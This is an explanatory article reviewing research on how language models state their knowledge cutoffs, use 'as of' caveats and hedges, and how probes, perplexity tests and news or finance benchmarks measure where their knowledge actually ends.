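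Among the other models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B both stated the prompted year every time. The 9B model's verb tenses matched that year in 1.1% of cases, and the 27B model's matched in 53.3%, the best tense result of any model tested. Gemma3-27B stated the right year in only 29.6% of cases. Larger models may narrow the gap between stating the year and matching tense to it, but the pattern is uneven, and the study included no frontier models.

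The date in an "as of" phrase can be current while the rest of the sentence is outdated. Suppose a chatbot without a search tool has a system prompt with the date September 10, 2026, and a user asks about Arizona's primary. It could write "As of September 2026, Arizona will hold its primary on August 4." The month comes from the prompt, while the future tense and the old election date come from training. A reader would probably notice the contradiction because August is already over, but the same claim would have looked fine in June.

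The experiments involved no currency caveats or search tools, so they don't show that "as of" phrases are always empty. A model whose verb tenses imply that it is 2023 could still report a search result correctly. The experiments also don't show that dates in system prompts are useless, since a model can use them to work out how old its training data is. The year implied by a model's tenses is little guide to what it remembers on a particular subject. When the researchers tried to infer the current year from models' factual knowledge, they got no clear answer.

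### Phrases from other chatbots' replies

Models may also pick up cutoff phrases from older chatbots. People have posted many chatbot replies online, and developers train models partly on text that other models generated, as Anthropic does for Sonnet 5.5. If enough of those replies contain "as of my last update in October 2023", a new model could learn the phrase along with the date, even if its own training data ends two years later.

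Nobody seems to have demonstrated this for a specific phrase. The closest evidence is the fine-tuning experiment in which van Adrichem and colleagues shifted the years in the examples. They started from the same base model each time, so the difference in the stated year came from the examples. But they changed every four-digit number in the data, whereas old cutoff phrases would make up a small part of a real training set. They also asked the model for the current year rather than its own cutoff.

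Wrong cutoffs in deployed models can't settle the question, because they have too many possible causes. The June 2024 cutoff that GPT-5.4 gave was apparently in its prompt, although it looks like a date inherited from an older model. One participant in dmarkin's thread said that GPT models are usually inaccurate about their own cutoffs, which we would expect whether they copied the dates from older chatbots or guessed.

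A model that identifies itself as another company's chatbot would be better evidence, since its developer has no reason to put that name in the prompt. Even then, the model could have learned the name from a news article about the other chatbot rather than from the chatbot's replies.

A model can certainly encounter another model's cutoff during a conversation, without any training. Users of the Claude apps can switch models partway through, so Opus 5, whose stated cutoff is May 2026, may receive a thread in which Fable 5.1 has already given its own cutoff as June 2026. Anthropic warns the model in the prompt that earlier messages may come from a different model and that a different cutoff in them may still be accurate. Without this warning, Opus 5 might repeat June as its own cutoff or treat the earlier message as a mistake.

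Researchers could test whether models inherit cutoff phrases by fine-tuning two copies of a base model on the same set of chatbot replies, with "October 2023" in the cutoff phrases of one set and "October 2024" in the other. They would then ask each model for its cutoff, with no date in the prompt. If the answers differed by a year, the models would have learned the date from the replies, because the rest of their training was the same.

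## Whether models know where their knowledge ends

A model that repeats its developer's stated cutoff correctly can still mislead, because the date is a poor guide to the model's knowledge of any one subject. The possible cutoff dates for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, vary widely. Anthropic gave March 2025 as the date up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) lists the developer's date as January 2025. In its tests, the model gave April 2024 when asked for its cutoff, and its accuracy on the benchmark's news questions dropped twice, in February 2023 and in December 2024.

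The gap between January and March may reflect Anthropic's separate cutoffs for reliable knowledge and for training data. But the cutoff for reliable knowledge is one date for every subject, and Anthropic's tutorial *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes models' knowledge as solid on well-covered topics and thin on rare, recent or niche ones. A presidential election produces thousands of articles within a day, while a new deadline for fixing a ballot signature in Arizona may produce a handful. This could be why Sonnet 4.6 gave Arizona's old deadline even though the new one was in force before the model's stated cutoff.

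### Old pages in new training data

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" and a way to measure it. For a resource such as Wikipedia, the effective cutoff is the date of the version that best matches what the model learned. The team collected 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, with a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's *perplexity* on these versions, which is a standard score for how badly a model predicts a text:

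$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th word or piece of a word, and $p$ is the probability the model gives it based on all the preceding text. A model that gave every word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1. The team averaged the scores for each month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

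Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J predicted Wikipedia articles best as they stood in March 2020, which is also the date of the Wikipedia copy in their training data. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model predicted articles best as they stood in mid-2019. Judging RedPajama's knowledge of Wikipedia by the date of that copy would be wrong by almost four years.

The developers of these models had published their training data, so the team could look for the cause. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data came from versions older than 2023. Much of it arrived through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, whose 2023 collections contain copies of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016. Developers try to remove repeated text, but their filters missed copies with small differences, such as extra spaces or different citation numbers. The developers of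 one Falcon model had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still had an effective cutoff for Wikipedia of around January 2020 because other sites reproduce Wikipedia articles.

Two versions of Pythia serve as a rough experiment. The standard version trained on data that included the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and the other trained on data from which the developers had removed duplicates. The second version did not have the sharp minimum at March 2020, and its effective cutoff was earlier. The effective cutoff therefore depends on how many copies of each version of a page are in the training data, as well as on the date of the newest one. If ten old pages give August 4 as the date of a primary and one new page gives July 21, a model trained on all eleven may well learn August 4.

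This evidence comes from models that are now old, and the explanation is hard to confirm for commercial ones. In the Allen Institute for AI's article *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Marone says the team also analyzed some closed models but couldn't verify the findings without access to those models' data. The method also finds the version that best matches a model's knowledge, not the latest information in it. That helps explain why its dates were further from the end of the training data than those from van Adrichem's verb-tense test.

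### Questions about the news

Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Pęzik and colleagues instead asked models 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven per week. They checked by hand that nobody could have answered the questions reliably before the news came out. In a typical question, they asked for the date of the actor Adan Canto's death. They told the models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. The researchers then used an algorithm to search for dates at which a model's average score fell abruptly.

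OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave its own cutoff as September 2021, but its scores didn't drop until September 2023, and OpenAI's stated cutoff is July 2024. On questions about events after the drop, it averaged 0.19 out of 2 and declined to answer only 32%, so nearly all the answers it attempted must have been wrong. A disclaimer that its knowledge ended in September 2021 would have been two years too early, and the model didn't answer as though its knowledge ended then.

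Grok-4, by contrast, gave a cutoff in late 2023, about a year too early, but its scores stayed high until late 2024, in line with the November 2024 cutoff given by its developer, xAI. Over the winter its refusals rose from 6.5% to 77%. The model mostly stopped answering in the right place even though it named the wrong date, so its refusals were a better guide to where its knowledge ended than its stated cutoff.

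Refusals also complicate the measurement. A model trained to decline questions about events after a certain date will score lower on those questions even if it learned about some of the events. Pęzik and colleagues acknowledge this and track refusals separately.

They suggest that the earlier of Claude Sonnet 4's two drops, in February 2023, marks the end of one phase of its training. But in their own results, twelve other models from eight other developers also have a drop within a week of that date, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase at the same time. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the companies may share a source of web data that has less material from then on.

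Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, tested newer models on a narrower subject, the past movements of the US stock market. Each prompt gave only a month between 2005 and mid-2026, and the model had to recall how the market moved afterwards, usually in 20 separate tries. Jia measured a model's cutoff as the last month for which it gave an outcome in more than a tenth of the tries. The cutoffs reported for the twelve models that recalled the direction better than chance range from December 2023 to October 2025.

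Seven of the twelve models have a stated cutoff, and for five of those the measured date was three to eight months earlier. GPT-5.5's measured date was June 2025, six months before OpenAI's date. Claude Sonnet 5's was October 2025, three months before Anthropic's date for reliable knowledge. The measured dates aren't exact, because they depend on the settings. When Jia changed the amount of randomness in three models' answers, one measured cutoff moved by four months.

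### Denying an event until the prompt changes

A date in the prompt can affect whether a model reports an event it learned about in training. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. OpenAI's stated cutoff for the model is October 2023, and the model replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When the researchers added a sentence to the system prompt giving the cutoff as November 2023, the reply began "As of my last update in November 2023" and gave the correct date and city, November 15 in San Francisco.

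The model's training was the same both times. The month in the caveat came from the prompt, as the June 2024 cutoff in GPT-5.4's replies apparently did, but here the answer changed along with the caveat. If the model remembered the meeting, its first reply poorly reflected what it knew.

The model may not have remembered the date. Officials didn't announce it until November 8, but the press was already discussing a November visit in October, and Paleka and colleagues concede that the model could have guessed the likeliest day. To tell memory from guessing, a researcher needs to ask many questions and know how often a guess would be right.

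### Knowing a value and claiming to know it

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, called FinDendro, for people who backtest financial forecasting methods, or try them out on past data. A backtest is misleading if the model has already learned the outcomes it has to predict. To prevent this, some researchers start the test period after the model's stated cutoff, ask the model what it knows, or tell it to answer as of a past date.

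FinDendro contains 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. There are 1,353 monthly figures such as inflation and exchange rates, 540 month-end stock prices from 50 large companies, and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The correct answer is always the value published at the time, not a later revision. For inflation in June 2023, the options are 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%, and the model faces three tasks:

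1. *Value*: it picks one of the four figures.
2. *Value and claim*: each figure appears twice, once with a claim to know it and once with a statement that the model doesn't know and is guessing. A second version of this task asks for a prediction instead of a memory, and the model says whether it already knows the outcome.
3. *Dated prediction*: the prediction question returns, but the prompt now tells the model to assume that today is May 31, 2023, and to answer as it would on that date.

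A model could do well on the first task without remembering the month in question, because many figures barely change from month to month. For 47% of the numerical facts, the correct option is the one closest to the previous month's value. Qian and colleagues excluded these facts when they measured knowledge. The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78% of months, so they gave equal weight to a model's accuracy on increases, cuts and unchanged months, which means a model that always answers "unchanged" scores one third. These controls left 1,340 facts, on which guessing would score about 27%.

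The team could then estimate two boundaries, one for what a model knows and one for what it claims to know. The first uses the threshold

$$T_K = C + \tfrac{1}{2}(B_K - C)$$

where $C$ is the score from guessing, 0.27, and $B_K$ is the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020. Knowledge ends in the last quarter for which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, is above $T_K$. A model that scored 0.83 on the older facts (an invented figure) would have a threshold of 0.55. Claims end in the last quarter for which the share of facts that the model claims to know is above half its level for 2015 to 2020.

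| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Cutoff the model gives | Developer's stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | None |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

GPT-5 provides the best evidence that a model can identify where its knowledge ends. Its accuracy and its claims of knowledge both ended in the quarter of its stated cutoff, and the date it gave was one month off. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it claimed knowledge for another seven quarters. When asked for its cutoff, it correctly gave Meta's date, December 2023. For these facts, a disclaimer of "as of December 2023" would have been two and a half years too late.

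Llama's gap remains six or seven quarters when the researchers lower the thresholds from one half to one third. GPT-4o's result is less stable, because its gap grows from one quarter to six.

Llama's knowledge extends later on other subjects. Pęzik and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B's scores on news questions last dropped in September 2023. Jia's stock market test found that the knowledge of the closely related Llama 3.1 70B ended in December 2023, the date Meta gives. The three teams chose dates by different rules, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but much of the difference is probably because recalling that an event happened is easier than picking the right price from four similar ones.

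### What GPT-5's "I don't know" meant

GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. It was right on 95% of the facts it claimed to know and on 61% of those it said it didn't know.

The 61% combines two periods. GPT-5 disclaimed 46% of the controlled facts from the period it had knowledge of, and was right on 75% of those. It disclaimed nearly all of the facts from after that period and was right on 33%, not far above chance. So "I don't know" was accurate for the later months, but for the earlier ones the model usually picked the correct value despite the disclaimer.

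That is less contradictory than it sounds, because a person can recognize the right price in a list without being able to name it, and someone who expects to be right three times in four may reasonably decline to say "I know". Qian and colleagues let the models only claim to know or deny knowing, and they caution that models might express their knowledge differently in free text. Still, the result shows that a model can have information about an outcome even when it says it doesn't know.

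The subject of the question also had a strong effect. GPT-5 picked the right stock price 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the prices, and GPT-4o never claimed to know one. For Federal Reserve decisions, claims and accuracy were much closer in all four models. The models may have learned not to claim to remember precise share prices, much as the officeholder rule in Anthropic's prompts attaches a warning to a type of question.

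But the claims weren't empty. All four models did better on the facts they claimed to know. Some of this advantage could arise simply because models both know and claim more about older periods, so the team also compared facts within the same period. GPT-5's advantage shrank from 34 points to 18, which is still substantial. It was 39 points for GPT-4o, 28 for Llama-3.3-70B and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and chance is an unlikely explanation for any of them. These models therefore had some ability to tell which individual facts they knew. (Whether a model also has an internal signal that a fact has changed is a separate question.)

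These facts all concern one country's economy and are mostly exact numbers, so the gaps may differ in size for election rules or company officers. The team ran each prompt only once, and newer models have superseded all four. Too much caution is also not a general trait of language models, since two smaller ones, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, were overconfident. They claimed to know about 70% of the facts but got only 36% to 37% of the controlled ones right.

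### Answering as of a past date

The third task is the most relevant to "as of" wording. One of its facts is Intel's closing price at the end of January 2021, $55.51. Asked to recall the price, GPT-5 chose 55.51, with a note that it didn't know and was guessing. The dated version of the prompt had it assume that the day was December 31, 2020, and predict the January price. It chose 55.51 again, with a note that it didn't know the outcome.

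One such answer could be luck, since there were only four options. They were about one typical month's movement apart, so an investor on December 31 couldn't have dismissed three of them as absurd, but would have been right about a quarter of the time by guessing. The full set of facts is more telling:

| Model | Claims to know: no date → past date | Accuracy: no date → past date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
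| GPT-4o | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |

When told to answer as if it were a past date, GPT-5 almost stopped claiming to know outcomes but was right just as often. Saying "I do not know the outcome" follows the instruction, since nobody knew Intel's January price in December. But a model that really lacked that knowledge would also be wrong more often. For months before its knowledge ended, GPT-5 was right on 82% of the answers it labeled as predictions, compared with 39% of all its answers for later months.

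A caveat from this task, such as "as of December 31, 2020, I expect Intel to close at $55.51", would give a date earlier than the information behind the answer. Chatbots that give an old election date "as of today" make the opposite mistake.

By contrast, DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to know more after receiving a past date, and Qian and colleagues don't explain why. Declaring a date changed the accuracy of all four models by at most a point.

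### When a declared date does change the answer

Other experiments have found that a date can change a model's answer. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told models to behave as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. With a cutoff in 2022, for example, a model should name Joe Biden as the current US president. DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time, but succeeded only 19.2% of the time when the later event influenced the answer indirectly. For example, a model with a cutoff in 2018 should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after the cutoff. Models that reason before answering did better on these indirect questions, with about 71% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50% for OpenAI's o3.

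These results are compatible with FinDendro's. A model that remembers both Biden and his successor can swap one name for the other. For Intel's price, the model has no earlier answer to swap in, so it would have to forecast without using what it remembers. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested that ability with nine models and 470 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. According to Jia, telling models to ignore later knowledge left a 52% gap in performance compared with questions whose outcomes they really didn't know.

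A date in the prompt can also make a model draw on what it remembers about that period. In another part of Jia's study, models had to forecast the market from real economic data with the date shifted by five and a half years. Jia compared how often they were pessimistic about crisis months, such as those of the 2008 financial crisis, with how often they were pessimistic about calm years. For Claude Sonnet 5, the difference was 45 points larger when Jia sorted the forecasts by the false date than by the true one. The model was following its memory of the period named in the prompt, not the period the data came from. Giving a date seems to work better for bringing up what a model knows about a period than for keeping later knowledge out.

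How the model begins its reply also affects whether it keeps to a cutoff. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B cutoffs up to nine years before a historical event and asked whether the event had ever occurred. They used only events that the model could date correctly, so the right answer under the cutoff was always "no". The model gave that answer 72% of the time. This rose to about 82% when the prompt had the model first state its cutoff in a short sentence, and to almost 90% when the model also recalled some relevant facts with their years. Stating the cutoff first also raised GPT-4o's success on indirect questions, like the one about the Olympics, from 50.5% to 64.6%. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its success to 25.1%, possibly because the reasoning brought up later events.

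Each word in a model's reply depends on the words before it. So even if the model has checked nothing, a sentence such as "My knowledge ends in 2018" can influence the answer if it comes before the answer, but not if it comes after.

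## Doubt and outdatedness as separate signals

Some caveats contain no date. "The governor is probably Tom Wolf" is a *hedge*, wording that lowers the speaker's commitment to a claim. Readers may take a hedge as a hint that the information is old, and a confident answer as a hint that it is current. These inferences are reliable only if a model becomes less certain of a fact when the fact changes.

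### Faithful hedges

Researchers often estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. If 12 of 20 further replies agree with the first one, the model's confidence in that reply is 0.6. A *faithful hedge* is one whose strength matches this consistency. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses "possible" for a confidence of 0.40 to 0.55 and "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70, so "likely" would be faithful here. A faithful hedge can still come with a wrong answer, as when a model names the same wrong governor 20 times out of 20 and says "certainly".

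Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, scored a reply containing the claims $a_1,\dots,a_N$ as

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} |D(a_n) - C(a_n)|$$

where $C$ is the model's confidence in a claim, estimated from 20 further replies, and $D$ is how certain the wording sounds. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated $D$ from 0 to 1. The researchers then sorted replies into ten bands by confidence and gave each band equal weight in the final score. A model that never hedges has $D = 1$ throughout, so its score in each band equals its confidence there, and the average is about 0.5.

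Most models did no better than that. The team tested 16 models on ten datasets, from trivia to mathematics. Without instructions to express uncertainty, average scores ranged from 0.36 for OLMo2-7B to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The models often didn't hedge, even when their answers varied widely. With the best of several simple prompts for each dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.45 to 0.52 and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 0.41 to 0.61.

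A model can get a high score with a stock caveat. If "possible" has a value of 0.5, a model that called every answer "possible" would be off by only 0.25 on average and would score 0.75, even though the hedge would carry no information. So it also helps to check whether a model's wording weakens as its confidence falls. In *MetaFaith*, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across datasets was between −0.22 and 0.23 for 14 of the 16 models.

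### Hedges on a model's own terms

A model could also use hedges in its own consistent way. If it wrote "perhaps" only when it was nearly certain, people would misread it at first but could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They asked the models to hedge when uncertain, then calculated each model's average confidence in the sentences containing each hedge.

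Within one dataset, these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences fairly well, with typical errors of 0.08 to 0.16. On a different dataset, the errors grew to between 0.12 and 0.29, with GPT-5's rising from 0.11 to 0.26. Different hedges also had similar averages, so a reader could infer little about the model's confidence from a switch from "possibly" to "probably".

The order of the hedges, from least to most confident, looked more stable, but much of that stability came from counting "no hedge" as one of the hedges. When the researchers left it out, the average correlation between rankings from different datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it barely moved for the small Qwen3-1.7B. For most of these models, whether the model hedges is more informative than which hedge it uses.

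Both quantities in the faithfulness score are also less precise than they look. Readers disagree about how certain a phrase sounds. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had people mark a range of confidence for each expression instead of a single number. The ranges were on average 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers also read the most doubtful expressions as more confident than speakers of the other languages did.

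A model's measured confidence depends on how researchers estimate it. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, applied three methods to the same written-out reasoning. On a set of expert exam questions, QwQ-32B got 11% right, and its average confidence was 0.82 by a method that uses the model's internal activity, 0.70 by resampling, and 0.61 by the probabilities of its words. Some of the disagreement probably comes from arbitrary scales, since the last method divides a raw score by eight and caps it at 1. Still, the same hedge can match the model's confidence by one estimate and be too strong by another.

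### Training models to hedge

Developers can train a model to hedge more faithfully. In Eikema and colleagues' method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, the model answers each trivia question ten times. Software measures how well each answer agrees with the others, a second model rewrites the answer to include a matching hedge, and the original model trains on the results. The training doesn't use information about which answers are right. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, OLMo2 13B originally named Bruce Beresford without any hedge. After training, it named Bryan Elsley and described that answer as unlikely. The training lowered this model's accuracy by between 0.5 and 3.6 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

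Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, had models write a confidence score after each sentence and rewarded scores that matched how consistent their answers were. The models also had to predict how well their scores would match. Replies with better-than-average scores counted for more in training if that prediction was accurate. Another model then replaced the numbers with hedges, which made little difference to the results.

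| Model | Training method | Faithfulness before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu3 8B | Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| OLMo2 7B | Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| OLMo2 13B | Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Metacognitive feedback | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | Metacognitive feedback | 0.54 | 0.83 |

The last two rows use a revised score and give results for the numbers before the rewriting. On that score, GPT-5 reached 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.70, even with a prompt designed to make their hedges faithful.

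The results for Faithful Uncertainty Tuning are close to the 0.75 that a model could get by always answering "possible", so the scores alone don't prove that the hedges follow the model's confidence. A breakdown by confidence level is better evidence. In the 2026 comparison, models trained with metacognitive feedback did about equally well at every level, while those trained with Faithful Uncertainty Tuning did poorly when their confidence was low.

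*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that ordinary post-training adds unwarranted hedges when a model summarizes documents whose main claim conflicts with what it has learned. On safety-related subjects, unwarranted hedges in Tulu-3 70B's summaries, such as "claims" where the source had "confirmed", rose from 2.3% to 4.9% after the model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Summaries that reversed the source's claim without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. The study didn't cover caveats about dates.

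### Confident answers about former officeholders

A hedge that faithfully reflects a model's confidence can still fail to warn that an answer is outdated. Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose training data ended in September 2022, named Tom Wolf when researchers asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024. Josh Shapiro had replaced him in January 2023. If the model gave Wolf's name 20 times out of 20, its confidence would be 1, and the faithful wording would be "certainly" or no hedge at all. That wording would get a perfect faithfulness score of 1, so training the model to hedge faithfully would train it to name Wolf without qualification.

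Answers tend to vary when the training data is thin or contradictory. Shapiro's inauguration came after the training data, so it did not make the data thin or contradictory. The metacognitive feedback team cautions that better self-assessment does not replace verification, and this case shows why.

Confidence is somewhat related to change, however. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) compared changeable facts, such as an athlete's team, with fixed ones, such as a place of birth. All six models tested were less confident about the changeable facts. Llama-2 gave the first word of its answer an average probability of 0.55 for fixed facts with a single answer and 0.28 for changeable facts. The gap was smaller in the chat version, at 0.88 and 0.79. Low confidence may therefore help to distinguish a question about a team's coach from one about a birthplace, but an observer needs other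 evidence to tell whether the coach has left.

### A probe for changed facts

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, looked for a signal of outdated knowledge inside the models. They took 1,342 facts about heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organizations and owners from Wikidata, a public database that records when people and organizations held a position. They turned these facts into 3,511 questions, each about one year between 2010 and 2026, and kept only years with a single holder throughout.

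A fact counts as changed for a particular model if

$$a^*(\phi, \tau_\theta) \neq a^*(\phi, t_{\text{now}})$$

where $a^*(\phi,t)$ is the recorded holder of position $\phi$ at time $t$, $\tau_\theta$ is the model's cutoff, and $t_{\text{now}}$ is April 2026, when the team copied the database. Pennsylvania's governorship changed after Llama-2's cutoff but not after that of Llama-3.1, which is December 2023. The label applies whatever the model answers, so a "changed" fact isn't necessarily one that the model got wrong.

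While a model works on a reply, it computes long lists of numbers called *hidden states*. The researchers recorded these at the first meaningful word of each answer and trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that multiplies every number by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, and the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training. A positive score $s$ predicts that the fact has changed. The team trained the probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing individual positions. They did this for six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B.

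They report the results as AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Despite the name, it has a simple meaning. Pick one changed fact and one unchanged fact at random. The AUROC is the probability that the changed one has the higher score, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{changed}} > s_{\text{unchanged}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{changed}} = s_{\text{unchanged}})$$

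Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two changed facts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two unchanged facts score 0.5 and 0.1, the changed fact scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The number of false alarms also depends on things like the system's threshold and how common changes are.

The probes reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93, while methods based on confidence, consistency or correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, close to chance. Among answers on changed facts, a common uncertainty threshold missed 55% of those that named someone who had left before the cutoff. The models gave 31% of these answers with more confidence than the median correct answer.

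A second reason the confidence-based methods did so badly is that these small models were often wrong about unchanged facts too. Llama-2 answered 279 questions about unchanged positions correctly and more than 1,700 incorrectly. Errors and doubt were common for both changed and unchanged facts, so they didn't distinguish the two. Stronger models may not have this problem. If a model knew most of the unchanged facts, most of its errors would be about changed ones, and a good error detector might find more of the changed facts.

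### The year in the question

A probe could score well just by using the year, because questions about 2012 are nearly always safe from later changes and questions about 2026 often aren't. When the team included all years, the AUROC was 0.94 to 0.98. The main results therefore use only years after each model's cutoff, which lowered the AUROC by 0.09 on average.

This control probably doesn't remove the whole effect, because 2026 leaves more time for a change than 2024 does. That matters if the labels depend on the year, which the paper leaves unclear. In an appendix, a question counts as changed if the holder in the year asked about took office after the cutoff. For a position that changed hands only in 2025, a question about 2024 would then count as unchanged, whereas the formula above counts it as changed. But the year is unlikely to explain most of the result, because the AUROC fell only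 from 0.919 to 0.881 when the researchers removed words about time from the prompts.

### How separate the signals are

The change probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and so do the weights of probes trained to predict correctness or uncertainty. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Between the change probe and the other two, its absolute value never exceeded 0.09, with a median of 0.025. These low values are weaker evidence of separate signals than they seem, since two directions picked at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

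In more informative tests, Elbadry and colleagues removed the correctness and uncertainty directions from the hidden states and retrained the change probe. Its AUROC moved by at most 0.002, or at most 0.006 when they removed ten directions for either property. The probe's scores had correlations of no more than 0.20 with uncertainty and 0.12 with correctness. Directions calculated more simply, from the difference between group averages, overlapped more, possibly because the models also gave wrong answers for most changed facts. The evidence from these six models supports a change signal that is largely separate from doubt.

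### Checking a fifth of the answers

To see how useful the signal is, the team simulated a system that can check only 20% of answers against the database. Each method ranked the questions, and the system checked the answers to those ranked highest.

| Ranking method | Changed facts among the 20% checked |
|---|---|
| Random order | 20% |
| Consistency of repeated answers | 24% |
| Probe trained on correctness | 29% |
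| Uncertainty about the answer's first word | 45% |
| Past rate of change | 49% |
| Probe trained on changed facts | 63% |

The past-rate method needs no access to the model at all. It uses the score

$$s = 1 - e^{-\rho\,(t_q - \tau_\theta)}$$

where $\rho$ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff and $t_q$ is the year in the question. A club that changed coaches five times in ten years has $\rho = 0.5$, so two years after the cutoff its score is about 0.63. This simple formula did better than every method based on the model's confidence.

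The figure of 45% for uncertainty about the first word is hard to square with that method's near-chance AUROC, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The gain in final accuracy was also smaller than the table may suggest: 76.5% with the probe, compared with 73.0% for first-word uncertainty and 71.7% for random checks. And every simulated check returned the right answer, which a real search wouldn't always do. (Whether developers should use such a signal to trigger searches is a question about system design.)

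### What the probe can be reading

As with the two versions of Arizona, a model given the same prompt has the same hidden states whether or not a fact changes after its cutoff, so the probe can't respond to the change itself. The probe can still have a high AUROC, because AUROC compares different facts, and some facts are more likely to change than others.

The change probe could be using the type of fact. Fierro and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and it separated changeable facts from fixed, single-answer facts 85% of the time on kinds of fact it had not trained on. But the type of fact can't be the full explanation here, because coaches, owners, chairs and heads of government can all change, and the change probe also worked within each of these groups. Its average AUROC was 0.81 for owners and 0.93 for heads of government.

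It could also use how often a position's holder has changed. But on questions where the past-rate formula had earlier changes to use, its AUROC was 0.709, compared with 0.905 for the probe. For positions with no recorded change before the cutoff, the formula can't rank anything, while the probe still reached 0.777.

The remaining possible explanation is the details of each case. By September 2022, Wolf was near the end of his second term, Pennsylvania bars governors from serving a third consecutive term, and the campaign to succeed him was under way. A model that had learned this would have good reason to expect a new governor. Similar clues exist for an aging chairman or a company with a buyer. The past-rate formula includes none of these details. A stronger baseline that included term limits, time in office and age might close part of the gap with the probe, but no such baseline was tested.

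The clues seem to come from text that mentions dates. The researchers counted how often each position's holders appeared near a time expression in Dolma, a public collection of training text. The AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest. Dolma isn't the training data of any of these models, so the counts are approximate. If the pattern holds elsewhere, such a signal would be weaker for a county's ballot rules than for a prime minister.

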